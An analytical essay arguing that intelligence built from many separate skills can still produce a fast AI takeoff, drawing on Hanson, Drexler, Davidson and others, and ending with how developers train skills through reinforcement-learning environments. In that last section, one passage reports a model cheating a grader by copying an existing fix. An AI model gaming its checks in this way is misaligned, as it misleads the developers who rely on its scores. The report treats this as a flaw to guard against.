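# Why piecemeal accumulation of AI skills is compatible with a fast takeoff

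## The view that intelligence consists of many skills

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that does a minority of human cognitive work to AI that exceeds people at nearly all of it. A *fast takeoff* lasts about a year or less, though some authors reserve "fast" for hours or days. The length matters because it determines how much time people have to notice and correct problems with these systems.

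Part of the disagreement about the length of takeoff comes from a disagreement about competence. On the *many-skills picture*, people and machines can do many kinds of work because they have many separate skills, none of which supplies most of their general competence. A *skill* is an ability to do one kind of task reliably, such as reading a balance sheet or finding the fault in a computer program, and it can grow separately from most other skills. A *gradualist* accepts this picture and expects AI competence to grow in many small steps. Some gradualists also infer that takeoff will be slow, but that claim needs its own defence.

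In current AI, the skills are in trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting a very large number of internal values to fit data rather than from rules a programmer writes. A developer can train a model once and then run many *copies* of it at the same time, all starting with the same skills, which nobody can do with a human expert.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eric Drexler have each worked out the many-skills picture in detail. Drexler wrote his version at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford.

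### Hanson's argument from modules

Hanson's argument grew out of a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who then shared a blog with him. They debated what Yudkowsky called "foom", the sudden rise of one self-improving system. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described a single project whose machine, past a certain point, improves mainly through its own work and eventually matches the combined intellectual ability of humanity. He sorted takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries), and thought a fast or moderate one more likely. Hanson found it hard to accept the idea of a *local explosion*, in which one project with a small share of the world's resources overtakes the rest of the world in a short time, such as a few weeks.

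Hanson starts by defining intelligence as an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. If that is all the word means, people can improve intelligence only by improving performance on the tasks that go into the average.

Hanson then says that a brain or a program does each task by combining many modules, parts that each do a limited job. Evolution has given the brain good modules, and programmers have spent some seventy years building libraries of them for computers. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a common factor, *g*. Hanson argues that this factor, which looks like evidence of a single ingredient, would appear even if each module varied independently of the rest.

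A small calculation supports him. Suppose each of two tasks depends on the sum of 100 modules, the tasks share 50 of them, and all the modules vary independently and by the same amount. Scores on the two tasks then correlate at 50/100, or 0.5, although no module accounts for more than a hundredth of the variation in either score. So *g* neither refutes the many-skills picture nor supports it, since a single ingredient would produce the same correlation.

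Hanson thinks that a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and that a system much better than everyone else at innovating across that range needs much better versions of thousands of modules. He offers no count to support this estimate, but his argument only requires the number to be large.

Finally, he thinks producing so many improved modules would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that made nuclear weapons or rockets could manage. The rest of the world has the same incentives and is also trying to innovate. Better software may well make it easier to write more software, but the project gains little on its rivals if this helps them nearly as much. Secrecy would keep rivals from building on the project's discoveries, but the project would also lose the revenue it could earn by selling them. The project also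 can't simply specialise in learning, because on this view being much better at learning means being much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

Hanson thinks that people who picture a single project inventing superintelligence are making a mistake that someone in the year 1000 might have made about industry. A person who heard then that something powerful called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have imagined a blacksmith inventing it and forging it himself. Industry is in fact spread across thousands of places, takes thousands of people to operate and needed thousands of inventions.

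This view depends heavily on the claim that no single design choice matters very much. Hanson bases the claim partly on his nine years as an AI researcher, which ended around 1994 and so involved an older kind of AI. In that time he never saw a choice of architecture (the overall plan by which a system's parts fit together) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. His essay *Irreducible Detail* (2014) gives a more general reason, which is that in several fields the best general theories themselves limit what any general theory could do. Thermodynamics implies that getting precise information about a physical system takes a lot of resources. Cryptographers know many ways to break particular codes and have no reason to expect a method that breaks all of them. If anyone could predict asset prices or future inventions cheaply, the profits would be so large that the opportunity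 should not last. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar. He argues that brains and software get their power from having many tools that are each less than fully general, and that the plan that organises the tools matters little compared with having more and better ones.

The analogy is suggestive, but the cases differ. A reader who commented on the essay distinguished systems with a fixed limit on predictability, such as heat, from systems that stay unpredictable because they adapt to each new theory, such as financial markets. Hanson does not show that designing a mind resembles either. His view is a plausible default, and the record of past software fits it.

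### Drexler's services

Drexler reaches a similar view by asking what AI developers do. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, lay out the argument as questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development. They provide services by performing tasks, and will eventually be able to automate human tasks generally. Research and development also consists of tasks to automate. Automating them leads to technology that improves technology, and then to what he calls comprehensive AI services, a range of services that grows until it covers nearly everything.

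Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the same year, gives the long version. Its central argument assumes that advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit. The parts of AI research that nobody has yet automated are human tasks, so advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all of AI research. The inference is valid, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption, which a sceptic about AI could reject at once. But the conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who takes advanced AI seriously.

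A *service* in this scheme is a bounded piece of work, such as translating a text. Translation may require wide knowledge of history or chemistry, but the system that translates does not also need the means to build new AI systems. Building them is a separate bundle of services, which Drexler lists as interpreting what people ask for, suggesting ways to do it, developing and testing a system, monitoring it in use, and upgrading it. The scheme is general because it can produce a new service whenever someone wants one, even though no single system in it needs to be able to do everything. Drexler's slides identify this capacity to produce new services with general intelligence.

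The practice Drexler described had already begun by 2019, when researchers were using automatic search to choose the settings of neural networks and to find better network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define the search space, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought that even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas.

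Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, became widespread soon after the report. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted well, although the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. This divergence is especially relevant to his expectation that different services would come from different systems.

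### Lumpy innovations and lumpy tasks

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a review of Drexler's report, Hanson distinguishes between the lumpiness of *innovations* and the lumpiness of *tasks*. He calls something lumpy when it comes in a few large pieces. He had long argued that innovations in AI are not lumpy, meaning that no one advance adds much to the total. Drexler argues that the tasks people want AI to do divide into many narrow services, which separate systems and firms can supply.

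The size of AI innovations can vary independently of the range of tasks each system handles. A single program could handle every task in an office, yet improve through ten thousand minor fixes. A thousand firms could each sell one narrow service, and a new training method could double the quality of all of them in a month. One therefore cannot infer from small innovations whether one system will do everything, or from narrow services whether progress will jump.

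Hanson gave his most detailed evidence that innovations are mostly small in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He says that most of the total value of the tools a worker, a company or a nation uses lies in specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most of the improvement will come in small amounts, because most of the value is in small tools. Even a large improvement to one large tool will be a small part of the whole. He adds that the best locomotive of each period since about 1800 got better fairly smoothly, with the biggest jumps making up a small fraction of the total gain. He says citations to academic papers follow the same distribution in every field, with the most cited papers taking a relatively small share.

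The locomotives are better evidence than the citations, which measure the credit researchers give one another and only loosely track how much an idea improved a working system. Hanson says he would be swayed by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or by signs of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, was a lump, but he does not think it was a larger one than computing had produced before.

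Narrow tasks have drawn more objections. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes in the review, expected services to come first because structured systems are available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought deep learning had shown that a system trained end to end on a whole problem beats one that engineers have divided into parts. He therefore expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build it. Another critic in the review argues that many complex tasks do not split cleanly, and that when many services need similar faculties, uniting them will be more efficient.

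Hanson answers with the economics of the firm. A company makes something itself when the work must be closely coordinated with its other decisions or when a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, it does better to buy. Hanson says most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow into the few giants that Marx and Engels expected. He expects large AI systems to keep a good deal of internal structure for similar reasons.

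The evidence so far favours the critics on this point. A single language model can translate, summarise and write programs without its developer building a separate system for each task. This is still compatible with the many-skills view, because a skill is an ability that can improve separately from most others, even when one network contains them all. Combining skills in one model does make each copy more useful, because every copy has all of them.

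### What the two men conclude

Hanson rejects the local explosion, but for more than twenty years he has forecast very fast growth. His conclusion is therefore narrower than his reputation as a sceptic suggests.

The forecast comes from Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper that he revised several times. He took estimates of world economic product over two million years and fitted them with a few periods, or modes, in each of which product doubles at a steady rate. To join one mode *x* to the next mode *y* he used the formula (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a), where a high value of *a* gives a sudden switch and a value near zero a very gradual one. In the version of May 2000 the fit gave *a* = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which is sharp, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which is so gradual that the model had it still under way.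 The doubling times in the fitted model are these (the speed-ups follow by division):

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size (for comparison) | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The economy's actual doubling time is nearer fifteen years, and Hanson attributes the gap to the unfinished transition. He then considers how fast the economy would grow if a further mode sped growth up by as much as one of the earlier changes did. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. A simpler model, which adds the modes together, gives a range from under three weeks to four years.

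Three ratios are very little evidence. By the December revision, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and his figures have changed since. In *Flexible Law Wins* he expects the world economy to shift within about five years to doubling every few weeks or less. In *AI risk, again* (2023) he expects the transition some time in the next few centuries and thinks it will last roughly a decade. The economy may then double every few months or faster, and growth might plausibly accelerate again within a year or two. He considers AI the most likely cause. Doubling every three months would multiply output by sixteen in a year, compared with growth of about five per cent at the current rate.

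One reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, objects that Hanson gives no rule for when such a trend applies. To work out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York could end the human race, one would study the bomb's effects, not the history of economic growth. Hanson responded in the comments that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates. It is fair to ask for one, but its absence does not make Hanson's own basis any firmer. The step from three past transitions to a decade for the next one is the weakest part of his case, though the module argument does not depend on it.

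Hanson is more confident in concluding from history that growth spreads. He writes in *AI risk, again* that large parts of the relevant world took off together in the earlier transitions. He expects many ventures to grow enormously fast side by side, with each remaining a small part of the total. Whether one project could still pull ahead is a separate question from how fast the total grows.

One can also accept his picture of intelligence without accepting his dates. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, based on how little progress experienced researchers reported in their own specialities over twenty years. Other gradualists measure progress differently. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu propose comparing the number of core competences that AI still lacks with the number it has gained in the past ten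 or fifteen years. They reject extrapolating from the small share of the economy that AI has automated so far, which would put full automation centuries away.

Drexler gives one of the fullest statements of the many-skills view, and his account allows for very fast progress. He describes self-improvement as happening across a whole system of research tools, in which stable programs build other stable programs. Earlier writers had imagined an agent that rewrites its own code and grows more capable each time. Drexler calls his version the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, because self-transforming agents would be harder to build. His model assumes nothing about how quickly or in what order people automate the tasks. He thinks basic AI research could become recursive and fast with little human guidance, while the products that reach users would still need careful human direction.

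Yudkowsky disagrees with both men about what competence consists of. According to *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson's account of a later debate, Yudkowsky holds that a few powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered. He points to the common factor in human test scores and to the way humans came to dominate chimpanzees. If he is right, one discovery might take AI most of the way to superhuman ability, and a short takeoff would need little further explanation. From here on, this report assumes for the sake of argument that competence consists of thousands of skills and that no insight delivers most of them at once.

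## Why small steps do not settle how long a takeoff lasts

The argument from many skills to a slow takeoff has two premises and a conclusion:

1. General competence consists of many skills, none of which supplies most of it.
2. Developers add each skill to AI separately.
3. Takeoff will therefore be slow.

The premises don't imply a long takeoff, because they concern how many pieces competence comes in and whether one piece depends on another, not how fast AI acquires the pieces. To reach that conclusion, a gradualist must also claim that the *rate of skill acquisition*, the number of skills AI gains per week or per year, has an upper limit that is low compared with the number of skills AI still lacks. If AI lacks *N* skills and nobody can add more than *R* a year, takeoff lasts at least *N*/*R* years, so a large *N* guarantees a long takeoff only if *R* is small by comparison.

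The missing premise is easy to overlook because "separately" suggests "one after another". If a house takes four months to build, one crew would need more than three thousand years to build ten thousand houses, while a thousand crews would need a little over three years. The crews can work at the same time because the houses are separate, so no crew has to wait for another. If skills are separate in the same way, developers can work on many at once, so the second premise is a weak reason to expect a higher limit.

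Hanson himself doesn't argue this way, as his forecasts of very fast growth show.

### Ten thousand skills

An invented example shows how much depends on the missing premise. Suppose AI lacks 10,000 skills, all equally valuable. The *step size*, meaning the share of total competence that one advance adds, is then 0.01%. The time developers need to add all the skills depends on the rate:

| Rate of skill acquisition | Time for all 10,000 | Time for the last 5,000 |
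|---|---|---|
| 10 a week throughout | 19 years | 9.6 years |
| 10 a week at first, doubling every 52 weeks | 200 weeks | 47 weeks |
| 10 a week at first, doubling every 13 weeks | 75 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 1,000 a week throughout | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

If an AI gains skills at a rate that starts at *r* a week and doubles every *d* weeks, the total gained after *t* weeks is (*r* × *d* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1). With *r* = 10 and *d* = 13, the first factor is about 188, so the total reaches 10,000 when 2^(*t*/13) is about 54, in week 75.

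People living through the 13-week doubling would find it hard to judge how much time was left. Each week would bring only about 5.5% more new skills than the week before, so nobody would see a jump. After half a year, AI would have about 560 of the skills, and developers would be adding 40 a week. The remaining skills would take another 49 weeks, but a forecaster who assumed that pace would continue would expect them to take four and a half years. Halfway through the 75 weeks, AI would have only 12% of the skills.

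These numbers are illustrative. Real skills differ in value and difficulty, and if developers add the easy ones first, the later ones will take more work, which could hold the rate flat or lower it. Yet every row of the table has the same step size, 0.01%, and the duration ranges from ten weeks to nineteen years. To rule out a takeoff of less than a year, a gradualist would have to show that developers will add fewer than about 190 skills a week on average, and the fact that the skills are small and numerous doesn't show that.

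### Step size, continuity and duration

Step size is also easy to confuse with continuity. Progress is *continuous* when it follows its trend without a jump. Both can vary independently of how long the takeoff lasts.

Large steps can add up to a slow takeoff. Suppose five insights each contribute 20% of competence, and researchers find one every ten years. Each step is two thousand times as large as those in the example above, yet forty years pass between the first insight and the last.

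Small steps can also produce a jump. If developers add 10 skills a week for five years and then, over a weekend, switch to adding 1,000 a week, the trend breaks even though no single skill is worth more than 0.01%.

Finally, continuous progress can be very fast. Scott Alexander compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point on it is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. He was reviewing a forecast by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

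The term "slow takeoff" has added to the confusion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, popularised it to describe progress without jumps. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues against this usage because a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. One reason is that useful systems arrive earlier in a smooth takeoff and can help to build their successors.

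Whether progress counts as continuous also depends on what one measures. In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that one can always find some continuous step in hindsight (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago became critical, it was almost critical. He also said that AlphaGo contained little innovation compared with the AI before it, yet broke the trend in how well programs played Go. Smooth inputs don't guarantee smooth effects, and skills that grow steadily could still bring abrupt success at tasks that need many of them at once. However, this is no reason to expect a jump in any particular case.

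### Definitions of takeoff speed

Writers who disagree about the speed of takeoff are often timing different things. Bostrom times the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it fast if it takes minutes to days. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, objects on her blog Planned Obsolescence that both end points are hard to define. She prefers to ask how fast physical technology will advance once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, those fields will make in each calendar year.

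Cotra uses this measure to compare the usual positions. In the "fast" view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to create technology that would have taken people centuries. In the "slow" view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but only as people automate the physical production that AI depends on. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all. A gradualist who expects the transition to last several decades is therefore much closer to the doubters than to the "slow" side of the debate.

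In 2018, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles in roughly 24 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expects growth to pass through intermediate rates like this because he thinks very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already be worth a great deal.

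Davidson restates this test in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) as a ratio between one doubling time and the next. He calls a takeoff fast if the ratio reaches four and slow if it stays at two or below. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was about two. At that ratio, world output could double in four years, then in two, then in one, growing eightfold in seven years. Growth in Christiano's picture is continuous, but it accelerates so strongly that most people would not think of it as slow.

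The doubling test can also classify steady progress as a fast takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on total output until just before it transforms the economy. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and this part grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output then grows by 12% in the first year, 83% in the second and 440% in the third. A one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling has finished, so the takeoff counts as fast under the test, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

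Davidson avoids this problem by separating what AI can do from the effect it has. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them, and that the changes would be profitable. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing power to run enough copies to replace the people who do the task.

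This measure comes closest to the idea of accumulating skills, but nobody can observe the percentage directly, whereas statisticians publish figures for world output every year. AI could also reach 100% long before the effect appears in economic output. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if the world's machines, buildings and technology stayed as they are. He expected AI to gain the abilities in about three years, and people to take about ten to put them to use across the economy.

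### Davidson's estimates

Davidson places AI systems on a scale of *effective compute*, the amount of calculation developers would have needed to train each system with 2020 algorithms. He calculates the length of takeoff by dividing the distance between two points on this scale by the speed at which developers cover it.

In one of his illustrations, training a weak system takes 10^30 operations and training one that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10^36, a millionfold gap. Spending on training grows 30% a year, the computation a dollar buys grows 40%, and the efficiency of algorithms grows 40%. These are continuous growth rates, so they add up to 110%, and developers cross the gap in ln(1,000,000)/1.1 years, or about 13. The calculation doesn't depend on step size, so the improvement in algorithms could come from ten discoveries or ten million.

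Davidson's best guess, about which he was very uncertain, was that AI able to do 100% of tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold a year. Developers would cross the gap in a little under six years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one.

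In 2023 he estimated that, even without a discontinuity in progress, a takeoff had about a 15% chance of lasting under one year and about a 60% chance of lasting under five. Across all scenarios, his estimates were about 25% for under one year and 50% for under three, assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100. He warned that these probabilities were not robust. They also depend on which tasks are counted. When he counted only AI research tasks, the chance of a takeoff in under a year fell from 25% to 10%. He expected AI to take over research tasks before most other work, so by the time it could do 20% of the economy's tasks, its help with research would already be speeding up progress.

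The size of the gap is the weakest part of the forecast. Part of Davidson's evidence for a small gap is that people can do far more kinds of work than chimpanzees, with brains that have only about three times as many synapses. His evidence for a large gap is that some tasks are much easier to automate than others. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most workers farmed, but the methods they used don't bring anyone close to automating the rest.

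Davidson notes that the comparison with chimpanzees treats intelligence as a single scale. A gradualist rejects that assumption, so they have reason to discount the comparison and expect a larger gap. The many-skills picture does favour a longer takeoff in this respect, because the last skills may be much harder to add than the first. But this depends on how much harder some skills are to add than others, and it would be equally relevant if there were fifty skills instead of ten thousand.

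According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. With newer data, his model's date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks moves from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The project measures takeoff from AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI developer to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. In the project's simulations, the last stage, after AI has replaced human AI researchers, sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until developers obtain more computing power.

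Davidson and his colleague Houlden have since estimated how much AI progress would speed up once AI has fully automated AI research. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, they give about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. These forecasts don't replace the 2023 figures, because they cover a different period.

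### The argument from the historical record

A gradualist can reply that history gives reason to expect the steps to keep coming slowly. Innovations have come at a modest pace for as long as anyone has counted them, and world output has grown by a few per cent a year for decades. Locomotives, Hanson's example, improved fairly smoothly for two centuries. If a rate has stayed within narrow bounds for so long, something is probably keeping it there. This is the gradualist's best reply because it is evidence about the rate itself.

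But the record is less steady than this suggests. Davidson used estimates of past world output by David Roodman to calculate how long successive doublings took (the growth rates here follow from his doubling times):

| Year | Doubling time (years) | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1,055 | 0.07% |
| 1500 | 539 | 0.13% |
| 1820 | 223 | 0.31% |
| 1870 | 83 | 0.84% |
| 1913 | 33 | 2.1% |
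| 1940 | 31 | 2.3% |
| 1962 | 26 | 2.7% |
| 1977 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 2000 | 23 | 3.1% |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.7% |

Growth has been fairly steady for about a century, but over the four centuries before 1913, the doubling time fell from 539 years to 33. If Hanson is right that most innovations are small, most were small in those centuries too, so small steps did not prevent a sixteenfold rise in the rate of growth.

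Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied a general form of Christiano's test to this kind of data. He looked for cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before within four times as many years. He found two, both in the early history of farming. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Estimates for such remote times are very rough, but no doubling since 3000 BC has met the condition, so anyone who predicts a sudden leap in world output needs a specific reason to expect one.

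This is good evidence for continuity but much weaker evidence about how long a takeoff would last. Suppose the doubling time, now about 19 years, began to shrink by a factor of 2.7 with each doubling, the same factor as around 1870. The next three doublings would take seven years, 2.6 years and just under one year. World output would be doubling annually in less than eleven years, although growth had never accelerated more sharply than it did in the nineteenth century. Nothing in the table suggests that this is about to happen, since no doubling after 1913 took less than half as long as the one before it. But someone who uses the record to argue against a fast takeoff has to explain why the last hundred years are a better guide than the last five hundred.

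Steady growth in world output may also be little evidence about AI. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expects output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, partly because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from changing the economy much. The growth figures so far therefore can't favour his forecast or the gradualist's, because they fit both. This is also a weakness in his position, since it leaves very little to check in advance.

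The most serious problem with the reply is that people made nearly all the innovations used to measure the recorded rate. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a researcher, who then works at a human pace for part of the day. These limits help to explain why the rate has changed slowly, but they apply only while people do most of the work.

Davidson gives a rough calculation, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces, of how much faster AI software could improve if AIs replaced human researchers. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He supposes that a doubling will be 100 times harder by the time AI can do all cognitive tasks, and so will take four million researcher-years, or 200 years for the same 20,000 people. He then estimates that developers could run 100 million copies of such an AI on the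 problem, each as productive per day as a person. They would finish the doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson allows about a month.

The improvement is the same size whoever makes it. But Davidson's calculation assumes that the copies can divide the work among themselves without waiting long for experiments or computing power. If they can't, the rate might stay much closer to its historical level even after people stop doing most of the research. A gradualist could defend the missing premise on those grounds, but the defence would rest on how AI research works rather than on how fast innovations came in the past.

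## What it takes to add one skill

How fast AI gains skills depends partly on how much work each skill takes. Adding a skill to a current language model usually means changing its *weights*, the internal values that training adjusts. Barber and Denain described how developers do this in a post for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They had interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at firms that sell training material to those companies.

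### How developers train a skill

Suppose a developer wants a model to turn a raw spreadsheet of sales into a table of revenue by region. People who do this kind of work write tasks and worked solutions. The model can learn directly from the solutions by reading the first part of one and predicting what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the written solution and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* describes the same method in robotics, where the examples are often recordings of a person steering a robot through a task.

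The model can then practise in a *training environment*, a simulated task with an automatic score. Here the environment would include a copy of a spreadsheet program, an instruction, and a *grader*, which is a program that compares the finished table with a reference solution. The model attempts the task many times in parallel, each time with a separate copy of the spreadsheet. Through *reinforcement learning*, the training program then makes the steps that led to high scores more likely and those that led to low scores less likely.

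In a simplified version, a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Suppose four of 64 attempts succeed. The average score is 0.0625, so each success is 0.9375 above the average and each failure is 0.0625 below it. The program adjusts the probability of each attempt's steps in proportion to that attempt's difference from the average. If all 64 attempts had failed, or all had succeeded, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

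Training tasks have to be hard but possible. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts before training on a task. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A task the model always fails can still be useful later, once practice on easier tasks has brought it within reach.

The grader is the hardest part to get right. For example, a model asked to fix a program may find a later version that already contains the fix and copy it, and training would then reinforce the cheating. The interviewees consistently said that resistance to such tricks is the most important quality of an environment, and one said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

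### Instructions and notes

A user can also give a model written instructions or notes from earlier attempts. This takes minutes and involves no training, so the model's weights stay the same. *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article on whether models can keep learning after release, explains that developers freeze a model's weights when they release it. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up stored text. This text can be long, because some models can take in one or two million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) at a time, and two million is about 25 novels.

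Notes work well for facts, such as which form a company uses for travel expenses, but it is less clear whether they can supply a skill. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks they can't. In his August 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that no one would learn the saxophone if each student tried it once, wrote down what went wrong and handed the notes to the next beginner.

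For many office tasks, a model learning a new skill is more like a clarinettist picking up a saxophone than a beginner. A model that reads instructions for one spreadsheet program can already use others. But there seems to be a limit to what a model can do without more training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that when a model can solve a task by calculating for longer at run time, paying for that is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of calculation. The user also pays for run-time calculation at every use, whereas the developer pays for training once.

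Training can also make old instructions unnecessary. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes guidance for users of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to this guidance, prompts and skill files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, and users should consider removing them if the model does better without them. This is practical advice, not a controlled test, but it suggests that instructions can substitute for training for a while and later hinder the model.

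### Tasks that developers can check and replay

Reinforcement learning requires a task to be *verifiable* and *replayable*. A task is verifiable if someone can easily and reliably check whether an attempt succeeded. It is replayable, or "grindable" as Patel calls it, if a developer can reset it and run many attempts in parallel under the same conditions. Repairing a program meets both requirements, and a thousand copies of the model can each work on an identical copy of the code.

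Patel argues that people have paid too little attention to replayability. His main example is *computer use*, in which a model operates ordinary software and websites by clicking and typing. Success is easy to check, for example by seeing whether an order went through, yet in August 2026 he found progress much slower than in programming or mathematics. A developer can't send a thousand copies of a model through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has already blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Developers therefore have to build clones of websites for models to practise on, which has taken a lot of human labour.

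How slow progress in computer use has been depends on the length of the task. Leading models scored between 79% and 85% on OSWorld-Verified, an older test of mostly short tasks, according to figures from their makers that R&D World (2026) collected in June. In *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, the company Browser Use reported that Fable 5 scored 80% on live websites, at a cost of $580.87 for 100 tasks. Neither result suggests that progress has stalled.

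Longer tasks are harder. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page reports results on 108 tasks, most of which take people over an hour. In November 2026 it listed two results for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, 44% and 31% of tasks completed in full, compared with 21% for Opus 4.8 and 9% for Sonnet 4.6. Steel.dev, which compiles scores on the same test, warns that the tasks and grading changed between releases. On the listed figures, Opus 5 completed about 1.5 to 2 times as many tasks as Opus 4.8. This is fast improvement, but the best models still fail more than half of the tasks.

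So Patel's description was already becoming outdated for short tasks, though his explanation may still be right. The scores don't test that explanation directly, because developers rarely publish how much practice a model had on clones. Patel also mentions other possible causes. Models see much less good visual material than text in early training, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

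Patel expects computer use to improve greatly once models can build accurate clones themselves, and researchers have begun to automate this. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) used language models to turn real websites into working copies. Their system can read each copy's internal state, so a program can check whether an attempt succeeded without relying on another model's judgment. Web agents then made up their own tasks and practised them. *Fara-1.5* (2026) combines live websites with synthetic ones that replace sites requiring a login or irreversible actions. Stronger models attempt the tasks, other programs judge the attempts, and three smaller models train on the results. *CUA-Gym* (2026) and *RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also aim to produce many checkable environments.

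Automation is further along in programming. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Dylan Patel (of the research firm SemiAnalysis) describe one automated system that starts with 450,000 proposed changes to public programs. A language model works out how to install each program, and the system keeps a change only if it makes failing tests pass without breaking others. This leaves about 21,000 tasks, just under 5% of the original proposals. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 programming tasks taken from public code. If people had written them at a typical price of $1,000 each, they would have cost about $25 million.

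Models can also build bad environments quickly. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website clones are buggy, carelessly coded by AI, and useless for training. Automation reduces the work of adding a skill only if checking a clone takes much less work than building it. Checking is easier for programs that come with tests than for a copy of an accounting system.

### What training environments cost

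The reported prices are rough, since most of them come from people who buy or sell environments:

| Item | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Simple clone of one website | about $20,000 |
| Accurate replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task, over its lifetime | about $2,400 |

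Kourabi and Patel give the website price and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these clones, which it can reuse for later models. Barber and Denain got the prices for replicas and tasks from their interviews. Exclusive access to an environment costs four or five times as much.

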